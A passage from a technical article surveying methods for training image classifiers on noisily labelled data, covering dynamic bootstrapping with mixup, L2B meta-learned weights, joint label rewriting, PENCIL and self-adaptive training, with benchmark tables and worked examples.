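| Fixed soft | 93.9 / 93.9 | 89.7 / 81.7 | 84.8 / 55.9 | 67.8 / 24.8 |
| Fixed hard | 93.8 / 93.8 | 89.7 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 56.4 | 68.0 / 25.7 |
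| Dynamic soft | 93.6 / 93.4 | 89.7 / 83.3 | 84.8 / 57.0 | 67.8 / 27.8 |
| Dynamic hard | 93.3 / 92.9 | 89.7 / 83.4 | 84.8 / 65.0 | 71.7 / 64.2 |

At 80% noise, dynamic hard bootstrapping raised the last accuracy by almost 39 points. Its effect at 50% was smaller, and accuracy still fell nearly 20 points from its peak. All five rows have the same best accuracy at 20% noise, and the same is true at 50%, probably because the peak came during the warm-up, when all five losses are the same.

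Dynamic soft bootstrapping barely helped, possibly because the program treated the soft target as a constant when computing gradients, so w only made each step smaller. With w = 0.90, the prediction for an example still moves towards its given label, but at a tenth of the usual speed. As the prediction approaches the label, the loss and w both fall, and the speed recovers. The hard loss also trains the model towards its own predicted class, so a high w can reverse the direction of training.

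### Mixing pairs of images

Even dynamic hard bootstrapping did worse overall than mixup, an existing technique that makes no attempt to find the wrong labels. Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel, giving one a share δ and the other 1 − δ, and trains the network on the blend. The loss is the same blend of the two losses:

x = δ x_1 + (1 − δ) x_2

loss = δ loss_1 + (1 − δ) loss_2

Arazo and colleagues drew δ from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 32, so it usually fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Each image is blended with a different partner every time, which makes it hard for the network to memorise the label of a particular image. A wrong label is also often blended with a correct one. This works less well as the noise increases. When 72% of the labels are wrong, both labels are wrong in about half of the pairs.

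The combined method replaces each of the two losses with its dynamic bootstrapping version. Each image keeps its own w and its own predicted class, which the program obtains by also running the unblended images through the network. Mixup slows memorisation, so the warm-up can last much longer, for 105 of the 300 epochs.

At high noise, the combination can fail because most examples have a large w and take their targets mainly from the network. If the network predicts "deer" for every picture, all of those targets become "deer" and that part of the loss drops to zero. Arazo and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty when the average prediction strays from an even split between the classes.

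| Method | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.7 / 94.6 | 86.8 / 82.9 | 79.8 / 58.4 | 63.3 / 26.3 |
| Mixup | 95.3 / 95.2 | 95.6 / 92.3 | 87.1 / 77.6 | 71.6 / 46.7 |
| Mixup, dynamic soft | 93.3 / 93.0 | 93.5 / 93.1 | 89.7 / 89.3 | 77.3 / 74.1 |
| Mixup, dynamic hard | 93.6 / 93.4 | 94.0 / 93.8 | 92.0 / 91.9 | 86.8 / 86.6 |

These are again best and last accuracies on CIFAR-10, but the cross-entropy figures differ from the previous ones because training lasted 300 epochs. With the hard loss, the gap between best and last accuracy nearly disappears. To check that the per-example weights were responsible, Arazo and colleagues kept mixup and fixed w at 0.2 for every example. The last accuracy at 80% noise fell from 86.6% to 74.6%, so the per-example weights had added 12 points.

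The method failed at 90% noise, where 81% of the labels are wrong. Accuracy peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, no better than guessing, despite the penalty. Two changes prevented this collapse. The first uses the clean probability, 1 − w, to set each image's share of the blend, so that an image whose label is probably wrong contributes little when mixed with one whose label is probably right. The second starts with soft targets and gradually turns them into hard ones by epoch 200, because hard targets make the loss fluctuate heavily when predictions are poor. With both changes, the network finished at 68.7%, but at 80% noise it finished at 77.8%, almost nine points below the version without them. A practitioner would therefore need some idea of the noise level to choose between the two versions.

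Here too, the results depend on how noise is counted. When Arazo and colleagues excluded the true class from the random draw, so that "80% noise" meant 80% wrong labels, the simpler version scored 46.3% and the modified version 74.1%.

All of these errors are random. On Clothing1M, where most errors are between similar garments, the method reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with just over 69% for cross-entropy. Arazo and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which fit the wrong labels after a single epoch of further training, so the losses no longer separated correctly labeled examples from mislabeled ones.

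### Learning the weights from clean examples

*Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces L2B, which sets the weights using a small validation set with verified labels rather than the size of the loss. It gives most weight to the training targets that improve the network's performance on that set. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one optimisation process adjusts the settings of another.

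Each training example has two weights, u for the given label and v for the predicted class:

loss = u × (cross-entropy with the given label) + v × (cross-entropy with the predicted class)

If u + v = 1, the loss is hard bootstrapping with w = v. L2B lets the sum vary. The prediction weight is then v/(u + v), and u + v determines how much the example counts relative to the others. L2B can therefore give an example no weight if neither its label nor the network's prediction is useful.

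At each step the program takes one small batch of training examples and another of clean ones. It works out how a tentative training step would change the loss on the clean batch, and how that change depends on each u and v. To a first approximation, the answer is a dot product of two gradients:

u ∝ (gradient of the clean loss) · (gradient of the loss on the given label)

The formula for v uses the predicted class instead of the given label. A positive product means that fitting this target would also reduce the loss on the clean examples. The program sets negative weights to zero, divides the rest by their sum over the batch, and uses the resulting weights in the real training step.

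For the deer labelled "horse", a step towards "horse" would tend to make the network worse at recognising the clean deer, so u should be close to zero. A step towards "deer" should give a positive v. Zhou and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images with this pattern. The correctly labelled doe also has a better chance of keeping her weight than under a loss-based rule, because a step towards her label can help the network recognise the clean deer even while it misclassifies her.

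Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 clean images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so it had only about ten clean images per class. For ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, they used 640 clean images alongside 20,400 training images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise. L2RW is an earlier method that learns a weight for the given label only.

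| Method | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.6% | 52.2% | 49.2% | 44.4% |
| Fixed hard bootstrapping, w = 0.2 | 61.8% | 54.2% | 50.2% | 45.8% |
| L2RW | 67.8% | 63.8% | 59.7% | 55.6% |
| L2B | 71.8% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 64.5% |

These are best accuracies, so they don't show how much accuracy each method lost later in training. The gain was smaller on ISIC2019 with 50% noise, where L2B scored 76.8% against 73.7% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, L2B scored 91.8%, against 87.2% for Arazo and colleagues' method and 85.0% for cross-entropy. A loss-based rule should work least well on asymmetric noise, but L2B also had 1,000 verified labels that the other two did not.

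Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered, again on CIFAR-100.

| Weights | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only (u = 0) | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Given label only (v = 0) | 63.2% | 57.5% |
| Both, with u + v = 1 | 64.8% | 59.1% |
| Both, free | 71.8% | 67.3% |

Training on predictions alone was worse than ordinary cross-entropy, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the network reinforcing its own early errors. Learning only the prediction weight (third row) was less than two points better than reweighting the given labels (second row). The larger gain came from letting the importance of each example vary as well. The size of that gain is uncertain because Zhou and colleagues describe the second row as essentially equivalent to L2RW, yet L2RW scored 67.8% at 20% noise in their main comparison, 4.6 points higher than the second row.

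L2B took 6.5 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with one V100 graphics card, the same as L2RW. Both require more computation than ordinary training because they need the tentative step and its derivatives. Dividing the weights by the batch total worked best on CIFAR-100 but made training unstable on ISIC2019, where other ways of scaling did better.

### How much clean data the weights need

A thousand verified labels may be cheap for photographs of animals but expensive for skin lesions. *CA2C* (2025) lists an extra clean subset, known noise rates and preset thresholds among the prior knowledge that limits existing methods. The published version of *L2B* claims that the method often needs "few to no validation samples". Zhou and colleagues had suggested using a subset of the training data with predicted labels instead, but predicted labels would bring back some of the confirmation bias that independent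 labels prevent.

Meta-Weight-Net trains a small second network to turn an example's loss into a weight, so it learns the rule that Arazo and colleagues derive from the beta mixture. It uses clean validation labels, but *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021) reports matching its performance with noisy validation labels and a loss that tolerates them.

Mean absolute error is a standard example of a tolerant loss. For a label k it equals 2(1 − p_k), and its sum over all c possible labels is always 2(c − 1), whatever the network predicts. Symmetric noise at rate τ therefore changes the expected loss to

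(1 − τc/(c − 1)) × (loss on the true label) + a constant.

Random errors in the validation labels shorten the gradient but don't change its direction, as long as the true label remains the most common one. If annotators consistently call deer horses, however, the validation set contains the same error as the training set, and the weights will favour examples with that error.

Clean labels do not guarantee good weights throughout training either. In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) analysed methods that learn one weight per example, such as L2RW. They proved that in a very wide network with two well-separated classes, the weights of correctly labelled examples first rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero. The weights stay there until the network fits the clean set. After that, nothing guarantees that the mislabelled examples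 stay excluded.

The reason is visible in the formula for the change in an example's weight, which is proportional to

r_i × Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) r_j.

Here r is the network's output minus the label, K measures how similarly the network treats two pictures, and j runs over the clean examples. Once the network fits the clean examples, every r_j is close to zero and approximation errors outweigh the signal. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of the mislabeled examples did drift slightly away from zero late in training. L2B's weights also depend on the gradient of the clean loss, so the same problem probably affects them.

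Zhang, Holtz and colleagues replaced the formula with a direct comparison of features. Their method finds the class whose clean pictures most resemble a training picture, then raises the picture's weight if its given label matches that class and lowers it otherwise. This comparison needs no tentative training step, and its effect on the weights does not weaken as the clean loss falls. With 2,000 clean examples, the method scored 73.2% on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, compared with 42.7% for ordinary training and 45.1% for fixed bootstrapping. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, it scored 87.0%, slightly below the best competing method's 87.3%.

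Researchers have also looked for better signals than the loss without adding clean data. *Meta Learning Dynamic Center* (2025) describes fitting a two-part mixture to the network's highest predicted probability for each example. The method replaces a label only if the network predicts another class with a probability above a threshold derived from the more confident group, so w is in effect either 0 or 1. A label stays unchanged when the network's prediction is uncertain, even if the loss is high, but a confident wrong prediction still replaces a correct label.

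### When correct labels receive a high weight

A loss-based weight can make its own errors worse. The correctly labelled doe started with a probability of 0.2 for deer and w = 0.90. Suppose the next epoch of training on the target "horse" reduces the probability of deer to 0.1. The loss against the correct label rises from 1.609 to 2.303, and with the same mixture parameters w rises to 0.99. The estimated probability that the label is wrong has increased only because the model was trained on the wrong target.

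The opposite error also sustains itself. If the network has memorised the label "horse" for an image of a deer, the loss is low, so w is close to zero and the given label keeps nearly all its influence. Consistent errors between similar classes are the most likely to persist in this way, because the network learns them early along with the correct labels.

The harm from dynamic hard bootstrapping is easiest to measure when the labels are clean. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, adding it to mixup lowered final accuracy from 74.4% to 66.2%. Arazo and colleagues explain that the losses in a carefully labelled dataset do not form two groups. The method fits two distributions anyway, and shifts weight from some correct labels with higher losses to predictions that are sometimes wrong.

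Before relying on the weights, a practitioner can check whether they pick out difficult pictures instead of mislabeled ones. If the histogram of losses after the warm-up has a single hump with a long tail, the second distribution probably describes difficult pictures. Comparing the average w of each class can also help. If cats have a much higher average than trucks, either the annotators made more mistakes on cats or cats are harder for the network to classify. Looking through a few dozen of the cats with the highest w will usually show which.

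## Rewriting the labels while the network trains

A bootstrapping loss leaves the wrong label in the training set and corrects for it again at every step. Rewriting permanently replaces the label, and the network learns from the new one.

In *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018) treated the true labels as unknowns and estimated them together with the network's parameters. Cordeiro and Carneiro note that relabelling suspect examples, or giving them less weight, has worked better than removing them.

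### The objective and the alternation

Let t be the current label of a picture, which starts as the given label and may change, and let p be the network's predicted probabilities. The objective has three terms:

loss = divergence + α × prior term + β × entropy term

divergence = average over the pictures of Σ t_c log(t_c / p_c)

prior term = Σ q_c log(q_c / m_c)

entropy term = average over the pictures of −Σ p_c log p_c

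The first term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the label and the prediction are the same distribution. While the labels are fixed, it has the same gradient as cross-entropy. In the prior term, q_c is the share of pictures that should belong to class c, and m_c is the average probability that the network gives that class. The entropy term rewards confident predictions, as it does in soft bootstrapping. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, Tanaka and colleagues mostly used α = 1.2 and β = 0.8.

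The program lowers this loss by changing the network and the labels in turn:

1. It trains the network on the given labels for about 70 epochs at a high learning rate, the factor that sets the size of each gradient step.
2. After each further epoch it replaces every label with the network's prediction.
3. It trains for another epoch on the new labels, then rewrites them again, and continues in this way until epoch 200.
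4. It discards the network, starts a new one from random parameters and trains it for 120 epochs on the final labels. This time the loss is the divergence alone, and the learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.002 in two steps.

A hard rewrite in step 2 sets the label to the most likely class. A soft rewrite stores all the probabilities, which minimises the divergence for a fixed network. Tanaka and colleagues used soft rewriting for their main results and averaged the predictions of the last ten epochs, because one epoch's prediction can be erratic. If the network gave the deer labelled "horse" a probability of 0.7 for deer in nine of those epochs and 0.3 in the other, the deer's new label would give deer a probability of 0.66.

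### The high learning rate

A method has to rewrite the labels before the network memorises the wrong ones, and Tanaka and colleagues found that a high learning rate delays memorisation. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on noisy CIFAR-10 labels with ordinary cross-entropy for 120 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.02, test accuracy peaked early and then declined, but at 0.2 it stayed high throughout.

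In a longer run, they trained at a learning rate of 0.2 for 200 epochs and then divided the rate by ten twice. During the first phase, the training loss was higher when more labels were wrong, which means the network was not fitting the wrong labels. After the cuts, the loss fell almost to zero, even with 90% of the labels replaced. The paper offers no theory for this. A plausible reason is that memorising a single picture takes fine adjustments to the parameters, and large steps on other pictures keep undoing them.

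The rate can also be too high. With 70% of labels replaced at random, validation accuracy was 79.5% at a rate of 0.005, 85.5% at 0.08 and 83.8% at 0.2. The best rate rose with the noise, from 0.01 on clean labels to 0.12 when 90% of labels were replaced, so choosing a good rate requires a rough estimate of how noisy the labels are.

The high learning rate is also the reason for training a second network. Networks normally gain their last few points of accuracy when the learning rate falls, but on noisy labels this is also when they memorise wrong labels. The second network trains once the labels are mostly right, so its learning rate can be lowered safely.

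### Collapse to a single class

The divergence alone is a poor objective because it allows the same collapse that Arazo and colleagues had to prevent at high noise. If the data contains 50 images of deer and 50 of horses, the network can predict "deer" for all 100, and the program can rewrite every label to "deer", which brings the divergence to zero.

Immediately after a soft rewrite, each label equals the network's prediction, so the gradient p − t is zero and training stops, whatever the predictions are. Averaging the predictions over ten epochs makes the labels differ slightly from the current predictions, but this difference doesn't consistently push the predictions towards one class.

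The table gives the terms for four states in which the labels have come to match the predictions. The assumed prior is half deer and half horses, and a confident prediction has a probability of 0.99.

| State of network and labels | Divergence | Prior term | Entropy term | Total at α = 1.2, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deer" for every picture | 0 | 1.61 | 0.06 | 1.98 |
| Half deer, half horse for every picture | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
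| "Deer" for deer, "horse" for horses | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| "Deer" for horses, "horse" for deer | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The prior term rules out the first state, because the average prediction is 99% deer when it should be 50%. The entropy term doesn't rule out that state, since entropy is low for any confident prediction. It rules out the second state, in which the network satisfies the prior by never making a confident prediction.

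No term in the loss separates the last two rows, so a network that sorted the pictures by background, half of them grass and half sand, would also reach the minimum. The given labels matter only because the network trains on them before the rewriting starts, so the first 70 epochs determine which of these solutions it approaches. At 70% symmetric noise, Tanaka and colleagues measured a validation accuracy of 38.0% when rewriting began at epoch 0, 84.7% when it began at epoch 50, and 85.5% when it began at epoch 70.

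*Supplementary Material for Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* also varies the two weights at this noise level. Values of α from 0.1 to 2.0 all gave between 85.5% and 86.0% accuracy, as one would expect of a term that mainly guards against collapse. Accuracy was more sensitive to the entropy weight β. It was 82.0% at β = 0.05, 85.5% at 0.8 and 30.3% at 2.0. The drop at 2.0 probably occurred because the large weight pushed the network towards confident predictions before it had learned enough.

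### When the class prior is wrong

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so Tanaka and colleagues could set the prior q_c to 0.1 for every class and know it was correct. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows the effect of a wrong prior.

Suppose that 70% of the pictures are deer and 30% are horses, but the prior is still half and half. A network that classifies every picture correctly now incurs a penalty of

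0.5 log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087.

It can reduce the penalty by calling some of the deer horses. Just after a rewrite the divergence exerts no pull, so only the other two terms matter. For a picture with a probability p of deer, the prior term pushes towards "horse" with a strength of

α × (0.5/0.3 − 0.5/0.7) × p(1 − p),

while the entropy term pushes towards the more likely class with a strength of

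β × p(1 − p) × log(p/(1 − p)).

With α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, the push towards "horse" is stronger whenever p is below 0.81. If the network rates a deer as 75% likely to be a deer, its prediction therefore starts to shift towards "horse", and the next rewrite stores part of that shift in the label. The push weakens as the average prediction approaches the assumed split. Clear pictures keep their class, but the distant doe is relabelled as a horse.

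When the true proportions are unknown, one can use the proportions of the given labels, as Tanaka and colleagues did on Clothing1M. Symmetric noise leaves these proportions unchanged in a balanced dataset, but asymmetric noise does not. If half of the deer in CIFAR-10 carry the label "horse", 5% of the given labels are "deer" and 15% are "horse", instead of 10% each.

A correct prior can supply information that the labels lack. At this noise rate, a deer is as likely to be labeled "horse" as "deer", so the labels alone aren't enough to identify the correct class. The even prior can resolve this ambiguity, because calling half of the deer horses would leave too few deer. It can't help with cats and dogs, because the experimenters swapped their labels in both directions, which left the size of each class unchanged.

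In *Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Yi and Wu (2019) objected to using the known class sizes and ran the method without them. At 50% asymmetric noise, their version had a best accuracy of 75.8% and a last accuracy of 68.4%, while Tanaka and colleagues had reported 84.6% and 84.7%. If the network misclassified half of the deer, trucks and birds, the three classes with one-way errors, it would lose about 15 points, close to the difference in last accuracy. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the class sizes, because Yi and Wu wrote their own implementation and do not explain what they used in place of the known sizes. Their version also had a lower best accuracy at 90% symmetric noise (54.4% against 58.0%), where the given labels are still evenly spread across the classes.

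The average prediction m_c is another weak point. Computing it over the whole training set at every step would be too slow, so the program averages over a single batch, which has 128 pictures on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, that is about 13 pictures per class. With 1,000 classes, a batch of that size would lack at least 872 of them, and the prior term would penalise the network for not predicting the missing classes, even though it is right not to. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation cannot handle many classes or classes of very unequal size.

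### How many labels the method recovered

Tanaka and colleagues kept 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation and corrupted the labels of the other 45,000. They counted a final label as recovered if its most likely class was the true one. The table gives the best and last accuracies, averaged over five runs. Its second column follows from how they drew the random labels, which could include the true class.

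| Labels replaced at random | Correct before | Correct after | Cross-entropy, test accuracy | Rewriting, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 98.1% | 91.0 / 87.0 | 92.7 / 92.9 |
| 30% | 73% | 95.1% | 88.4 / 72.2 | 91.4 / 91.5 |
| 50% | 55% | 91.8% | 85.0 / 55.3 | 89.6 / 89.8 |
| 70% | 37% | 86.4% | 78.4 / 36.6 | 85.9 / 86.0 |
| 90% | 19% | 58.3% | 41.1 / 20.4 | 58.0 / 58.3 |

At 70% noise, rewriting the labels raised the number of correct ones from about 16,700 to 38,900. The gap between best and last accuracy disappeared at every noise level, although thousands of labels were still wrong.

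Unlike the original errors, the remaining ones are mistakes that the first network made consistently. The second network learns them as if they were true, which makes the confirmation bias permanent. In the bottom two rows, its test accuracy almost equals the share of correct labels. Random errors do less harm until the network memorises them. In the 50% row, 8.2% of the labels were wrong after rewriting and the new network reached 89.8%, whereas ordinary training on labels with 9% random errors peaked at 91.0%.

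With 40% asymmetric noise, about 20% of all labels were wrong, and rewriting reduced this to 4.8%. Accuracy at the end of training was 91.7%, compared with 75.7% for cross-entropy. With 50% noise, 11.9% of the labels were still wrong after rewriting. Most of these were probably labels for cats and dogs, since guessing between those two classes would alone leave 10% of all labels wrong.

Rewriting failed when the label errors followed visible features of the images. Tanaka and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with ones made by clustering features from a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. About 62.5% of the new labels were correct. A network trained on them had a lower training loss than one trained on labels with 30% symmetric noise, although more of them were wrong. Rewriting relies on a high loss to identify errors, so it left too many of them in place. Tanaka and colleagues describe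 this as a limitation of the method. It applies to any labels that come from another network, because that network's mistakes also follow visible features.

On Clothing1M, rewriting the labels reached 72.2% accuracy, while cross-entropy reached 69.2% at best in the same setup. This three-point gain is smaller than the gains on CIFAR-10, as one would expect when most errors are between similar garments.

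### Hard and soft rewriting

Tanaka and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewrite by running the first stage for 1,500 epochs at 70% symmetric noise. After each epoch, the hard versions changed either all the labels or only the 50, 500 or 5,000 that differed most from the predictions. The soft version changed every label a little. It converged faster than any of the hard versions and recovered 86.0% of the labels, compared with 85.9% for the best hard version, which changed 500 labels per epoch.

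Networks trained on these labels scored 86.0% and 85.7%. The difference is small and comes from one comparison, so the main reason to choose soft rewriting is that it is simpler, since nobody has to decide how many labels to change. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the advantage to the confidence stored in a soft label. The next table, from the main experiment at the same noise level, shows how reliable that confidence is.

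| Highest probability in the label | Number of labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 27,591 | 97.5% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 7,368 | 82.2% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 3,351 | 70.6% |
| Below 0.90 | 6,690 | 53.3% |

The labels are overconfident, since those with a confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 are right only 82% of the time. Ranking them by confidence is still useful because the least confident 15% contain about half of the errors, so a practitioner with time to check some labels by hand could start there. A soft label of 0.6 deer and 0.4 horse also pushes the second network less firmly towards the wrong class than a one-hot label would.

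Soft labels can also come from other knowledge. *Self-Relaxed Joint Training* (2024) deals with medical images graded by severity, where the classes have a natural order. It derives soft labels from the noisy hard ones and uses both kinds of label to select clean examples and to train the network.

### Labels as parameters in PENCIL

Yi and Wu's method, PENCIL (short for "probabilistic end-to-end noise correction in labels"), changes the labels gradually by gradient descent. Each picture has a list of label scores u, one for each class, and its current label is t = softmax(u). The program starts with a score of 10 for the given class and 0 for the others. With ten classes, this gives the given label a probability of 0.9996. At every training step the program updates the network as usual and also updates the labels of the pictures in the batch:

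u ← u − λ × (gradient of the loss with respect to u)

The step size λ is very large, between 200 and 1,200 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100. Each image contributes only a small part of a batch's average loss, so its label would hardly change with an ordinary learning rate.

PENCIL's objective also has three terms, with c for the number of classes and y for the given label:

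loss = (1/c) × reversed divergence + α × compatibility loss + (β/c) × entropy term

reversed divergence = average of Σ p_c log(p_c / t_c)

compatibility loss = average of −Σ y_c log t_c

The entropy term is the same as before. The divergence has the label and the prediction in exchanged places, which matters because the program moves the labels by their gradient. Yi, Wang and Wu (2022), in *PENCIL*, the longer version of the paper, derive the gradients for both directions. For the label score of class c they are

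p_c-to-t_c (reversed): t_c − p_c

t_c-to-p_c (ordinary): t_c × (log(t_c / p_c) − D),

where D is the ordinary divergence for that picture. Take the deer labelled "horse", with three classes and predictions of 0.2 for horse, 0.7 for deer and 0.1 for dog. At the start, the label's probability of deer is only 0.000045. The reversed form gives the deer score a gradient of −0.70, so the score rises quickly. In the ordinary form, the factor t_c reduces the gradient to −0.0005, and the correction barely begins. When Yi and colleagues tried the ordinary form on CIFAR-10, the number of correct labels did not change. Tanaka and colleagues could use it because they replace the labels outright and need no gradient.

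The entropy term keeps the labels changing by pushing the network towards predictions more confident than the current labels. For a fixed label, the sum of the two terms that involve the network is lowest when the network's prediction for class c is proportional to t_c raised to the power 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.8 this is the fifth power, so a label of 0.6 deer and 0.4 horse trains the network towards 0.88 deer and 0.12 horse. The label then moves towards that prediction.

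PENCIL has no class prior. Its compatibility loss guards against collapse instead, because rewriting every label as "deer" would produce a very high loss on pictures whose given label is "horse". For asymmetric noise at rates of 40% and 50%, Yi and Wu set α to zero, which removes this protection. They also reduced λ steadily to zero so that the labels stopped changing before late errors could build up.

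The stages resemble those of Tanaka and colleagues, with 70 epochs of cross-entropy, 130 epochs in which the labels change and 120 epochs on the final labels. The learning rate is high in the first two stages and falls in the third. The main difference is that the third stage continues training the same network instead of starting with a new one.

### What PENCIL recovered

At 70% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the number of correct labels rose from about 16,000 to about 39,000 out of 45,000, almost the same as with Tanaka and colleagues' method. The network's final accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 33.3% for cross-entropy. At 90% noise, it was 60.8%, compared with 16.3%.

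Yi and Wu tuned the learning rate and λ to the noise level for these runs. On CIFAR-100, they used one setting throughout, which is closer to working without knowing the noise level. For asymmetric noise on CIFAR-100, a share of the labels in each class is changed to the next class in the list.

| Noise on CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | PENCIL, last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 58.7% | 73.9% |
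| Symmetric, 40% | 48.2% | 69.1% |
| Symmetric, 60% | 37.4% | 57.8% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 18.1% | failed |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 59.2% | 74.7% |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 42.7% | 63.6% |

At 60% symmetric noise, results varied widely across the five runs (standard deviation 3.9 points), and at 80% the method failed. Yi and Wu explain that the correct labels had become a minority too weak to start the correction. That cannot be the whole reason, because only 19% of labels are correct on CIFAR-10 at 90% noise, and PENCIL still beat cross-entropy there by a wide margin. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many pictures per class, so at 80% noise each class has only about 100 correct labels. The network's predictions at the end of the first stage are probably too poor to improve the labels, and the fixed setting may have made this worse.

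PENCIL did little harm when the labels were good. On CUB-200, a carefully labelled set of 11,788 bird pictures, it scored between 81.8% and 82.6% at six settings, compared with 81.9% for cross-entropy. On Clothing1M it reached 73.5%, above Tanaka and colleagues' 72.2%, but part of the improvement may come from Yi and Wu's choice of about 260,000 training pictures in which each given label occurred equally often.

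### How much of the given label remains

Tanaka and colleagues argue that Reed and colleagues' method works less well at high noise rates because the given label always stays in the target. When the labels are fully rewritten, the target contains only predictions, so a wrong given label no longer contributes to the loss.

Rewriting can also remove a correct label, such as the doe's. If the network predicts "horse" for her throughout the ten epochs before a rewrite, "horse" replaces "deer" as her label. Later rewrites can restore "deer" only if training on other pictures changes the prediction. This hardly matters on clean CIFAR-10, where 99.9% of the labels survived the rewriting and test accuracy did not fall. It should matter more when the first network is less accurate or when some classes are rare.

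PENCIL lies between the two, and its formula shows how far. For a fixed prediction, the label stops moving when (t − p)/c + α(t − y) = 0, which gives

t = (p + αc y) / (1 + αc).

This is a soft bootstrapping target with w = 1/(1 + αc). For CIFAR-10, Yi and Wu mostly used α = 0.1, which makes w = 1/2. The given label then keeps at least half of the probability, so no label can change to another class. But in their experiments more than 20,000 labels changed to the correct class, so their code probably weighted the given labels less than the published formula implies.

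Anyone implementing PENCIL from the paper should therefore test smaller values of α. The code repository *Third-party implement of paper 'Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction'* includes a warning that the published settings did not give good results. Its example uses α = 0.01, at which the formula leaves the given label a share of about 9%. The warning is weak evidence, but it agrees with the calculation.

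The given labels are worth storing even when the rewritten ones are much better. Yi and colleagues repeated PENCIL's last two stages up to three times, each time starting from the improved network but resetting the labels to the given ones, because errors left in the rewritten labels might otherwise accumulate. In a single series of runs at 70% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.4%. At 10% noise, where the first pass had left little to correct, it rose from 93.5% to 93.8%.

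## Using a running average of past predictions as the target

Once a network has memorised the label "horse" for a picture of a deer, its current prediction is also "horse", so blending the label with the prediction doesn't correct the error. An average over earlier epochs still includes the predictions made before memorisation. Tanaka and colleagues averaged predictions over ten epochs before rewriting a label, mainly to smooth out erratic predictions. Self-adaptive training and early-learning regularisation keep a running average of the predictions for each picture and update it throughout training.

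Both use the same update:

average ← μ × average + (1 − μ) × prediction

The momentum μ is the fraction of the old average kept at each epoch. At μ = 0.9, a prediction made ten epochs ago has 35% of its original weight, and at μ = 0.7 it has 3%.

If the running average is only recorded and not used in training, it eventually fits the wrong labels too, just later than the network does. Suppose the average is 0.8 for deer and 0.1 for horse when the network memorises the wrong label, horse, and starts predicting 0.05 and 0.9. At μ = 0.9, the average for deer stays higher for five more epochs, and then horse overtakes it. Liu and colleagues observed the same delayed fitting on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise when they trained on the given labels with cross-entropy and computed the averages separately. To prevent memorisation, the average has to influence training while it is still right.

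### Self-adaptive training

*Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) uses a running average of the network's predictions as the training target. Each target starts as the given label and stays fixed for the first 60 epochs. After that, it moves a tenth of the way towards the network's prediction in every epoch (μ = 0.9), while the network trains on it with cross-entropy.

Huang and colleagues prefer a running average to a fixed blend for two reasons. A single prediction is unstable, partly because the program randomly crops and flips the pictures, and a fixed blend can never give the true class more than the prediction weight w. With the running average, the given label's share after k updates is μ^k, so w is in effect 1 − μ^k, which rises from zero towards one and passes 1/2 at the seventh update.

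The table shows how the target for the deer labelled "horse" changes, assuming that the network keeps predicting 0.1 for horse, 0.8 for deer and 0.1 for dog.

| Update | Horse | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
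| 8 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The target changes class at the ninth update, in epoch 69. Even if the network assigned deer a probability of 1, the change would take seven updates.

The method also weights each example's loss by the largest entry in its target, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. The deer picture's weight falls from 1 to 0.49 around the change of class and then climbs towards 0.8, so the picture counts for less while its class is uncertain.

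In reality the prediction does not stay put, because the target favours "horse" for the first eight updates and the network trains towards it. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what decides the outcome. If the prediction moves a share a of the way to the target in each epoch, the two meet at

((1 − μ) × first prediction + a × given label) / (1 − μ + a).

With a = 0.02 and μ = 0.9, the prediction and the target meet at 0.67 for deer and 0.25 for horse. With μ = 0.99, the target moves too slowly, and they meet at 0.27 for deer and 0.70 for horse. So the correction succeeds only if the target moves faster than the network memorises.

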